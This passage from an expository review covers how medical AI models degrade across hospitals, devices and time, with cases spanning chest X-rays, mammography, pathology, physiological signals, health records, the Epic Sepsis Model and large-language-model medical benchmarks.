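Losses this large are probably not typical. The network described earlier lost little of its AUROC when it moved from NIH X-rays to CheXpert, while Rafferty and Rajan's networks fell from 0.90 to 0.51 between the same two collections. Their results also varied a lot with the type of network. Those trained on CheXpert scored from 0.54 to 0.88 on PadChest, and the researchers trained each one with a single random seed. The training or data preparation may have made these networks unusually fragile. For comparison, *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* reports losses of 10–25% on unseen populations.

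### Images or labels?

A model's score can fall at a new hospital because the images or the labels differ. In all four collections, most or all of the labels come from software that read the radiologists' reports, and it makes mistakes. In one MIMIC-CXR example, the radiologist wrote that nothing suggested pneumonia, but the software labelled the X-ray as pneumonia.

For a study by Rafferty and Rajan, two radiologists checked the labels that software had extracted from the original reports for 120 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert. Each radiologist agreed with only 49–59% of the labels in either collection. For pneumonia in CheXpert, one agreed with 35% and the other with 15%. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 CheXpert X-rays, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of those cases, so the software had usually misread the report. The radiologists also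 disagreed with each other about roughly a fifth of the X-rays, which suggests that the image alone is often not enough to determine the correct label.

Bad labels still can't explain the whole pattern. They lower internal scores too, and those were good. Because a model may have learned to reproduce the errors in its training labels, wrong labels at a new site lower its score only if the errors there are different. But MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert used the same labelling software, and models trained on one did poorly on the other, with average AUROCs of 0.63 in one direction and 0.52 in the other. ChestX-ray14 and PadChest used different labelling methods on reports in different languages, and models trained on one did fairly well on the other.

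This comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the images, because the patients also differ and the same program can make different mistakes on reports written in different styles. A cleaner test would keep the patients and the reference standard the same and change only the machine.

### A software update that tripled the recall rate

A similar test happened by accident in Scottish breast screening. Researchers ran a commercial AI program called Mia on 55,916 past screenings from 2016 to 2019, all from five machines of the same make and model. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, so the labels didn't depend on software. The researchers looked at the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests.

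Mia ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But at the threshold its vendor had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of them, whereas the screening service recalled 5.0%. The vendor had never evaluated Mia on this model of machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions.

The vendor then used some of the local data to set a new threshold, but Mia's recall rate suddenly jumped on four of the machines, on a different date for each. According to the image files, each jump coincided with an update of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly recall rates ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the update and from 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards. Mia had not changed, and a change in the women is unlikely to explain the jumps, because the updates came at different times and the first human reader's recall rates stayed about the same.

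The remedy was to use two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from before the update and 0.4319 for images from after it. On the 45,444 screenings not used to set them, this cut the recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%. But Mia also flagged fewer of the 303 cancers that screening had found, 277 compared with 298 at the original threshold. The first human reader had flagged 261, with a recall rate of 5.4%.

Resetting a threshold also requires local data with enough cancers, which are rare in screening. The data from after the update included so few that the researchers had to give the vendor 35 extra cases. Many screening centres would struggle to do this by themselves.

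*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger study, found a similar effect with a different program. It tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women from five English screening services. The system's recall rate was 6.3% on images from an older Hologic machine and 10.9% on images from the Selenia Dimensions.

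In other respects the system transferred well. It found 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed at screening or in the next 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was only slightly lower. It performed well at all five services, which used different equipment and ways of working. The developers had trained it on data from many countries and manufacturers, and they set a separate threshold for each service.

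The researchers later ran the system in the background at two of the services, without letting it influence care, and found that thresholds based on data from around 2016 were too low. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, two to three times the human rates. After about two weeks they raised the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The system still ranked cases as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data. Equipment was only part of the reason the thresholds had to change, because the mix of women and the behaviour of the human readers had also shifted.

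### Large pretrained pathology models

Pathology foundation models learn from far more varied data than even Google's system did. Developers train them on huge numbers of tissue images, mostly without diagnoses. The model converts each small piece of a slide, called a tile, into a list of numbers, and a laboratory can then train a simple classifier on those numbers. One might hope that a model trained on slides from so many laboratories would ignore differences in stain and scanner.

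*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models and found that the numbers they use to represent an image predict the medical centre more accurately than they predict the tissue or the type of cancer. When classifiers using these numbers got the cancer type wrong, the errors traced back to images of other cancers from the same centre.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PathoROB, a public benchmark for this problem. Its robustness index is based on the tiles that a model represents as most similar to a given tile. Some of these neighbours have the same biology but come from a different centre, and others have different biology but come from the same centre. The index is the number in the first group divided by the total in both groups. If a tumour tile's neighbours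 include 30 tumour tiles from other centres and 10 healthy tiles from its own, the index is 0.75. A model unaffected by the centre would score close to 1.

According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, 20 foundation models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to do better. Standardising the stain colours and statistically correcting the models' numbers, even together, did not fully remove the drop in performance between centres.

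Further training helps more. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained ten models to be less sensitive to stain and scanner, which raised their average index from 0.72 to 0.87. Before retraining, one of the models, Phikon-v2, grouped lymph node tiles from five Dutch centres by centre, regardless of whether they contained cancer. Tiles from the three centres that shared a scanner formed a single cluster. After retraining, the model grouped the tiles largely by whether they contained cancer, even though the retraining used no data from these centres. Average scores on other pathology tasks also rose slightly. The researchers work for Waiv, which develops such models, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports gains for every model it covers,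 with scores converging at around 0.9.

There is also some direct evidence of transfer. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* describes controlled experiments on soft tissue tumours, which are rare and look very different from one another. Three foundation models, UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, performed encouragingly well across stains and scanners, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

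Large pretrained models have reduced the problem, and further training can probably reduce it more. But the robustness index measures which tiles a model treats as similar, and a good score doesn't guarantee that a fixed threshold will keep working. Scanning the same slides on a second machine tests this directly, because the tissue and diagnosis stay the same. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026), a paper on detecting dividing cells, summarises such tests as showing that AUROC barely changes but the probabilities shift, so a fixed threshold gives a different sensitivity.

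## How physiological signals and health records differ from training data

Heart and brain recordings and health records also depend on where they were collected. A recording varies with the device and how it is attached to the patient. A health record depends even more on local habits, since most entries exist only because staff ordered a test, gave a drug or chose a code.

### What the recorder does to the signal

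An electrocardiogram (ECG) measures small voltages on the skin as the heart beats, and an electroencephalogram (EEG) measures much smaller ones on the scalp. Many watches and finger clips shine light into the skin and measure how much comes back out, which changes with each pulse of blood.

An ECG recorder samples the heart's electrical signal a fixed number of times per second. Suppose a model was trained on ECGs with 500 samples per second, and a hospital gives it recordings with 250 without converting them. A heart that beats once a second produces a beat every 250 samples, which in the training data meant half a second, so a normal heart rate of 60 beats per minute looks like 120. Converting the recordings to 500 samples per second corrects the timing but can't restore fine detail that the recorder never captured.

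Recorders also filter out noise, and the right filter depends on the purpose. Breathing and loose electrodes make an ECG drift up and down, so bedside monitors often remove everything below about 0.5 Hz. This steadies the line but can distort the ST segment, the part of the trace that doctors check for signs of a heart attack. Diagnostic ECGs usually keep frequencies down to about 0.05 Hz. A filter that removes everything above 40 Hz rounds off the sharp spikes. Mains electricity causes interference at 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, so a model trained on recordings from both could use any interference left after filtering to recognise the continent, much as the pneumonia network could recognise the hospital.

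Recordings also depend on how the electrodes are set up. If a nurse swaps the two arm electrodes, one of the ECG's twelve standard views of the heart turns upside down. A watch usually records only one view, so a model that needs all twelve can't use its recordings. Each EEG channel is the difference in voltage between two points, so choosing a different reference point changes the channels even if the brain activity is the same.

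Movement can also distort physiological signals. Blinking and chewing can produce larger EEG voltages than the brain does, and walking can produce a rhythm in a wrist sensor that looks like a pulse. If researchers record people lying still, or discard the noisy stretches, the data used to train and test a model will contain little of the interference that occurs in real use.

Some measurement errors depend on the patient's body. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, cite a finding that these devices miss low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Any model that uses the readings as input is subject to the same error.

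The setting changes how often the disease or event occurs. Many seizure recordings come from epilepsy units, where doctors may reduce a patient's medication to capture seizures. At home, the same patient may go weeks without a seizure. A detector that checks every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day, so even with 99% specificity it would raise about 86 false alarms on a day without seizures. The same detector would look excellent in a test on short clips, half of them containing seizures.

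### Why a missing value is informative

Unlike an X-ray, in which every pixel has a value, a health record lacks most of the measurements it could contain. A lactate test can show that the organs are short of oxygen, and doctors usually order one because a patient looks unwell. Patients with a lactate result are therefore sicker on average than patients without one, even if the result is normal. Statisticians call this informative missingness.

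A model can learn that a patient who has a lactate result is in danger, whatever the result shows. This works until a hospital adds lactate to its routine admission tests. Healthier patients then have results too, and the model may overestimate their risk.

Developers also have to decide how to fill gaps in patient records. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (Pardo, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes PADS, a pair of neural networks that predict death and discharge in intensive care. If nobody has measured creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in the past hour, PADS reuses the last value. A creatinine result from yesterday therefore looks the same as a stable one that staff have checked every hour. For the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the inhaled air, PADS has one field for ventilated patients and another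 for everyone else, and it fills gaps in either with zero. No living patient has a ratio of zero, so the networks can learn to treat zeros as a sign of how staff were treating and monitoring the patient, which differs between hospitals.

The researchers took the networks trained on records from a Boston hospital and ran them, unchanged, on three other collections. The table gives the AUROC for each task.

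| Records | Death | Discharge within 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Boston (source of the training data) | 0.942 | 0.716 |
| Bern | 0.868 | 0.570 |
| Many US hospitals | 0.834 | 0.552 |
| Amsterdam | 0.489 | 0.651 |

The Boston figures are inflated because most of the test patients were also in the original training data. The Amsterdam result for death is no better than guessing. Missing inputs are probably not the main reason, since the network did fairly well in Bern, which lacked five of the 16 inputs, while Amsterdam lacked only one. The researchers also checked that the fields and units matched. They attribute the poor result to differences in the patients and in how staff take measurements.

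Pardo and colleagues restored the Boston network's performance by continuing to train it on each hospital's own records, which raised the AUROC for predicting death to between 0.955 and 0.986. However, they scored this task on the last 48 hours of each stay, when many dying patients are visibly deteriorating, so these numbers don't measure how well the network gives early warning.

### When hospitals define the outcome differently

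Reusing the Boston network didn't help with predicting discharge. A network trained from scratch on local records did as well or better in all three external collections. This makes sense because the date a patient leaves intensive care depends on health but also on factors such as free beds and local rules, whereas death means the same thing everywhere. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) draws the same contrast and lists the onset of sepsis and readiness for discharge among the outcomes that institutions may label differently.

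Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Researchers can identify past cases from billing codes, doctors' notes, treatments or a formal set of criteria, and Abdelqader and colleagues point out that each choice yields a different model. One common standard, Sepsis-3, requires worsening organ function and a suspected infection. Researchers often infer the suspicion from records showing that a patient had a culture taken and received antibiotics. If one hospital gives antibiotics at the first sign of fever and another waits, the same patient can count as a sepsis case only at the first. This method may also miss patients whom doctors failed to treat.

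A consistent label can also measure the wrong thing. Abdelqader and colleagues describe an algorithm that US health systems used to decide who should get extra care. Its developers trained it to predict future healthcare costs as a proxy for future need. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients, largely because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. An ordinary test set with the same cost labels would not have revealed this.

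### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known failure of a model based on health records involves most of these problems. Epic Systems, which makes the record-keeping software used in many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

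In 2021, Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues published an independent test of the model on adults admitted to Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the 27,697 patients had 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these (67%), even though it triggered alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Of the roughly 6,900 hospitalisations with an alert, 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

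Part of the gap between this result and Epic's came from different definitions of sepsis. The Michigan researchers used criteria from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare. One of them said in IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts. He considered a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

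A sepsis alert is useful only if it comes before doctors have recognised the condition. Hospitals assign billing codes after the fact, and the codes don't show the hour sepsis began. The first version of the model also used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, that order can raise the score, and a careless evaluation would count this as a successful prediction.

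Other hospitals got very different results with the same version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), this version uses the Sepsis-3 definition and is trained on each hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set a threshold at each one that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

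| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
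| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version, running silently on the same patients, did clearly worse, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The second version's AUROCs fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Some of its advantage may come from the labels, since the researchers judged both versions by Sepsis-3 and only the second was trained on it.

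The threshold score needed for the same sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across the sites in the table, even though every site had already adapted the model to its own patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and process blood, so the exclusions ranged from about a tenth of sepsis cases at Emory to almost a third at Michigan. Counting those cases as missed lowers the sensitivity at the chosen thresholds from 60% to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Some of those patients were probably too sick on arrival for any warning to help, but a hospital needs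 to know about them when deciding whether to rely on the model.

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the result also depends on what counts as one prediction. The table's results are based on whether a patient's score ever crossed the threshold before sepsis began. If each score is instead judged by whether sepsis began within the next four hours, Michigan's AUROC falls to 0.75, and staff would have to evaluate 69 high scores to find one case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the workload without making the alerts more accurate.

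The second version was already guiding care during the test, so an alert might have prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. The researchers identified sepsis partly by these treatments and tests, so this could make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring.

Epic reported that as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

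### Testing on later years

Records also change over time within a single hospital as staff adopt new software, codes and treatments. A random split hides these changes because it puts patients from every year in both the training and the test data, so the model learns from records made later than some of those it is tested on.

In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) measured how models perform on data collected after their training data. Their method, EMDOT, trains a model only on data up to a chosen date, tests it on each later period, then moves the date forward and repeats the process. They applied it to six sources: a US cancer registry, two collections of COVID-19 cases, intensive care records, liver transplant candidates and chest X-rays. They also trained models on random splits of all the years for comparison.

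Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had AUROCs from 0.837 to 0.935 with random splits on the seven tasks that used records. When the researchers broke these results down by date, the AUROCs were mostly higher than those of any model a hospital could have built by then.

The most dramatic changes were in the cancer registry. Its records run from 1975 to 2013, and the task was to predict whether patients would survive for five years. In 1988 the registry introduced a new set of codes for how far a tumour had spread, and models for lung cancer suddenly improved. In 2003 it stopped using those codes, and many models that relied on them got much worse, even though the tumours hadn't changed. Testing on a random split would reveal little of this decline, because the training data would include patients from after 2003.

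Models trained on the whole history were generally less affected by the change than models trained on the latest four years, probably because they had also learned to make predictions without the new codes. But in the national COVID-19 data, where the disease and its treatment changed quickly and there were plenty of cases, models trained on recent months did better.

The time-ordered tests also changed which model looked best. On random splits, a small neural network matched or beat the alternatives for all three cancers in the registry. Logistic regression overtook it once the models were about 30 years old for breast cancer, five for colon cancer and four for lung cancer. A hospital that expects to keep a model for years might reasonably prefer logistic regression, the simpler of the two.

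Performance was fairly stable for the intensive care records, liver transplants and chest X-rays. But the intensive care and X-ray collections give dates only to within three years, which could hide sudden drops. A time-ordered test can also detect only the kinds of change that have already happened, so hospitals still need to monitor a model after release.

This sort of testing takes less work than collecting data from another hospital, since it needs only the dates. Zhou and colleagues found that none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health had done it. One obstacle is that people who prepare medical data for public release often remove the dates to protect patients' privacy.

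### Two results from 2026

Models based on health records usually do worse at new hospitals, but how much worse varies a lot. Yesil (2026), in *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation*, summarises a review of 28 studies, with 60,796 patients, of models that predict whether a patient's temperature will fall below 36 °C during surgery. Their average C-index, which equals AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.84 in internal tests and 0.76 in external ones. Specificity was as low as 0.58 in some external tests.

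Many of the models also predicted events during an operation using information from that same operation, such as its total length, which nobody knows until the surgery is over. A test on completed records can't reveal this problem unless the developers remove everything that staff would not yet have known at the time of the prediction.

A model for delirium, a state of sudden confusion common in older hospital patients, did much better. Friedman, Parchure and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*, describe its use at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The hospital system then ran it without retraining at a second hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside. Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, reports an AUROC of 0.91 there, compared with 0.94 at the original hospital, even though Morningside's patients were older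 and had different reasons for admission and rates of dementia. The positive predictive value was 25.9% at Morningside and 19.4% at the original hospital.

The two hospitals belong to the same health system, so they probably share more software and note-writing habits than two unrelated hospitals would. This is especially important because the model reads clinical notes. After the model went live, the rate at which staff detected delirium at Morningside rose from 9.2% to 19.6%. This may be a real benefit, but if staff check flagged patients more carefully, they will find more delirium among them, and the flags will look more accurate.

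Some delirium models lose more performance than others at new sites. One model in *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (2026) scored 0.848 internally and 0.824 externally, while one in *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* (2026) fell from about 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.78. Performance can also vary among the new sites. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) includes a model with an AUROC of 0.911 internally and 0.760 to 0.865 at four other sites, so testing it at only one of them could have misled a developer about its performance elsewhere.

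## How clinical text and patient conversations differ from benchmark questions

People use large language models to answer medical questions, summarise records and talk to patients. Distribution shift is harder to measure for these models because their developers disclose little about the training data. Anyone can download the NIH X-rays and compare them with another hospital's, but outsiders can't check how many hospital notes or patient messages a language model has learned from. They can only compare the test questions with what doctors and patients type in practice, that is, P_test(*x*, *y*) with P_use(*x*, *y*).

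Secrecy about training data makes it harder to tell internal test sets from external ones, because testers can rarely rule out that a model has already learned from text that has been online.

Conversations are also difficult to use as tests because a patient's second message depends on how the model replied to the first, whereas an X-ray is the same whichever model reads it. A stored conversation therefore can't fully test a new model, which might have asked the patient a different question.

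### Test questions in the training data

Many medical benchmarks are public, along with their answers. If a copy ends up in the training data, the model may reproduce the answers without working through the cases, and its score will overstate how well it handles new patients. This is called leakage, and it resembles putting one person's X-rays in both the training and test data. Developers can search their data for exact copies, but paraphrases and translations are harder to find. A model that searches the web can also look up answers that were never in its training data.

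Outsiders can avoid leakage by writing new questions, or they can alter old ones and see whether the score drops. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct answer in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". Accuracy fell sharply across leading models, in some cases by more than a third. This suggests that the models relied partly on familiar answers. But the altered questions may also be harder, because a model has to reject every named diagnosis instead of choosing the most plausible one.

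Leakage can also distort comparisons between models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* covers a study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on several medical benchmarks. These included MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, and HealthBench, a set of health conversations. Both are public, so some of the general models' advantage may come from having trained on them.

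### One headache in four forms

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues wrote ten new medical scenarios to avoid leakage. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that needs emergency treatment. The invented texts below show how the same complaint might appear in four kinds of writing.

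| Form | Text | Missing | Irrelevant or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question | "A 20-year-old man develops a severe headache that peaks within a minute. He has a stiff neck and bright light hurts his eyes. He has no fever. What is the most likely diagnosis? (A) Migraine (B) Meningitis (C) Subarachnoid haemorrhage (D) Sinusitis" | Nothing needed for the answer | The options guarantee that one of four diagnoses is right |
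| Published case report | "A healthy 20-year-old student developed a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. A CT scan ten hours later was normal. A lumbar puncture then showed signs of bleeding, and angiography revealed a ruptured aneurysm." | Dead ends and routine results that the doctors left out | Journals prefer unusual cases, so a rare diagnosis is a better guess than it would be in a clinic |
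| Hospital note | "20M, HA since Fri eve, ?migraine. Photophobia. Neck NAD. No allergies. Some relief w/ paracetamol. CT head if no better." | How quickly the headache began | "?migraine" is only a guess; "NAD" (nothing abnormal detected) may be a template's default; relief from paracetamol doesn't rule out bleeding |
| Patient's message | "awful headache since the cinema last night and light really hurts. neck's stiff too, prob from the seat? got exams next week so could it just be stress" | How quickly the headache began; whether he has a fever | The seat and the exams, which the patient offers as explanations |

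The speed of onset is the most important clue, and a patient may not know to mention it. In the study by Bean and colleagues, two people acting out this scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. Only one said the headache had come on suddenly. That person received advice to seek emergency care, while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

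The extra detail makes a haemorrhage more likely, so the difference between the answers wasn't arbitrary, although the researchers present it as inconsistency in responding to similar messages. The model's mistake was to reassure the first person without asking how the pain began. Even without a sudden onset, those symptoms could mean meningitis. An exam question can't reveal this kind of mistake because it already supplies the missing detail.

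### What the usual tests contain

Most published tests don't use the kinds of text that hospitals and patients produce. According to Handler's summary, *The State of Clinical AI (2026)*, a report by a Stanford-Harvard research network, cites a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI. Nearly half tested models with exam-style questions, and only 5% used real patient data. Very few measured whether the models recognised uncertainty.

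Models now get almost perfect scores on medical licensing exams. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) argues that these exams do not adequately reflect the complexity and variety of clinical practice. MedHELM instead groups its tests by the tasks a model might do, such as planning treatment, writing up a visit or preparing educational material for patients.

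The format of a question can greatly affect a model's score. Yesil Science's *Medical AI fails at real-world clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark built from 1,245 real cases in orthopaedics and sports medicine. The best models got more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, but only about 60% of the open-ended tasks that combined text and images. The open-ended tasks were probably harder in other ways too, so the lack of answer options may not explain the whole gap.

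Multiple-choice questions also leave out part of a doctor's work because they supply the list of possible diagnoses. Early in a visit, a doctor makes this list, called a differential diagnosis, and uses it to decide which tests to order. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) covers a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, who found that models were very accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at producing a differential diagnosis.

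Models can still do well with material from real care. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), researchers gave an OpenAI model the medical profiles and histories of emergency patients. The model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Handler describes a collaboration between OpenAI and Penda Health in Kenya in which an AI system reviewed urgent care visits in the background and reduced diagnostic and treatment errors across tens of thousands of patients. In this kind of use, however, trained staff usually question the patient and decide what to record, while a chatbot that talks directly to patients has to do both itself.

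### Passing image tests without the image

Some benchmarks pair a short case description with a scan or photograph. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether models needed the pictures to answer multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. They changed the questions in several ways and compared each model's accuracy before and after.

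*Nature Medicine* published the work in 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The percentages in the table come from the 2025 preprint. Most rows use 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Random guessing would get 20% of these right.

| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
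|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove image, 1,141 JAMA questions | 86.6 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 80.5 → 78.4 | 69.9 → 68.9 |
| Remove image, 743 NEJM questions | 80.9 → 67.6 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 75.9 → 66.5 | 66.9 → 37.3 |
| Remove image, 175 questions that need it | 66.3 → 37.7 | 67.4 → 37.1 | 61.7 → 37.7 | 58.9 → 33.7 | 46.3 → 3.4 |
| Reorder options, no image | 37.7 → 32.0 | 37.1 → 33.1 | 37.7 → 31.4 | 33.7 → 33.7 | 3.4 → 0.6 |
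| Reorder options, with image | 66.3 → 70.9 | 67.4 → 70.3 | 61.7 → 64.0 | 58.9 → 55.4 | 46.3 → 46.9 |
| Replace one wrong option with "Unknown", no image | 37.7 → 42.9 | 37.1 → 45.7 | 37.7 → 34.3 | 33.7 → 42.3 | 3.4 → 4.6 |
| Replace all four wrong options, no image | 37.7 → 20.0 | 37.1 → 17.1 | 37.7 → 20.0 | 33.7 → 17.1 | 3.4 → 2.3 |
| Replace all four wrong options, with image | 66.3 → 90.9 | 67.4 → 92.6 | 61.7 → 89.1 | 58.9 → 85.1 | 46.3 → 84.0 |
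| Swap image to make another option correct, 40 questions | 83.3 → 51.7 | 80.8 → 47.5 | 76.7 → 52.5 | 71.7 → 37.5 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

A sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, scored poorly throughout, with 38.2% on the JAMA questions even when it had the images.

Most of the JAMA questions can evidently be answered from the text alone, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

The results on the 175 questions are more troubling, because GPT-5 got 66 right without the image, when guessing among the five options would get about 35. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the model had been getting clues from the original options. It may have reproduced an answer to a published question from its training data, or used patterns in how question writers choose wrong answers. Neither would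 help with a real patient's scan, because there are no options to choose from.

Reordering the options gives much weaker evidence. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 5.7 percentage points (ten questions) without the image and rose by 4.6 points with it. The researchers say the rise may be partly due to chance, and the fall could be too.

When the researchers swapped the image, the four newer models' scores fell by 24 to 34 points. A model that had memorized the original image or answer would show this kind of drop. But the test had only 40 questions, and the new images may have been harder to interpret.

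GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it often refused to answer. Refusing is the right response to a question that can't be answered, but the benchmark counts it as wrong. The other models could raise their scores by guessing, even though a doctor would prefer a refusal.

GPT-5 made some use of the images in the study, since its accuracy on the 175 questions rose from 37.7% without them to 66.3% with them. However, the models' explanations sometimes described features the image didn't contain, including when the answer was correct. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini.

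Newer models have superseded these, but altered questions still cause problems. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max on cases with changes to the patient's story. Emotional wording cut GPT-5's main score by 39%, from 6.53 to 3.98, although some models did better with such changes. In 5 of 40 cases with contradictory information, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement while the other three kept theirs. Judgements about which cases were urgent were much more stable, and only about 5% changed. Patients often write emotionally and contradict themselves, so these changes are closer to real use than reordering answer options.

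### The model alone and the model with a person

A model that can produce the right answer does not always help the person using it. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each person received one or two of ten scenarios and had to choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind that choice. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their normal sources, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

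Three doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others listed the relevant conditions. When given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was equally good at choosing an action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

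Information was lost in both directions between people and models. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out necessary details, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. For example, someone with gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of cases, depending on the model, but many people then left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Only 34% of these were relevant, and people struggled to tell which ones to keep.

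Part of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave a better chance of being correct, and people named only 1.33 on average. The participants also weren't ill, and real pain and worry could change how people describe symptoms and how carefully they follow advice.

The researchers then checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it for that scenario gave a correct answer. The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, choosing the right action in 57.3% of cases and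 naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action in all ten trials or in none. Simulated patients and real people named a relevant condition most often in different scenarios.

The three models are now old. Better models may gather more of the missing information and explain their advice more clearly, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they do.

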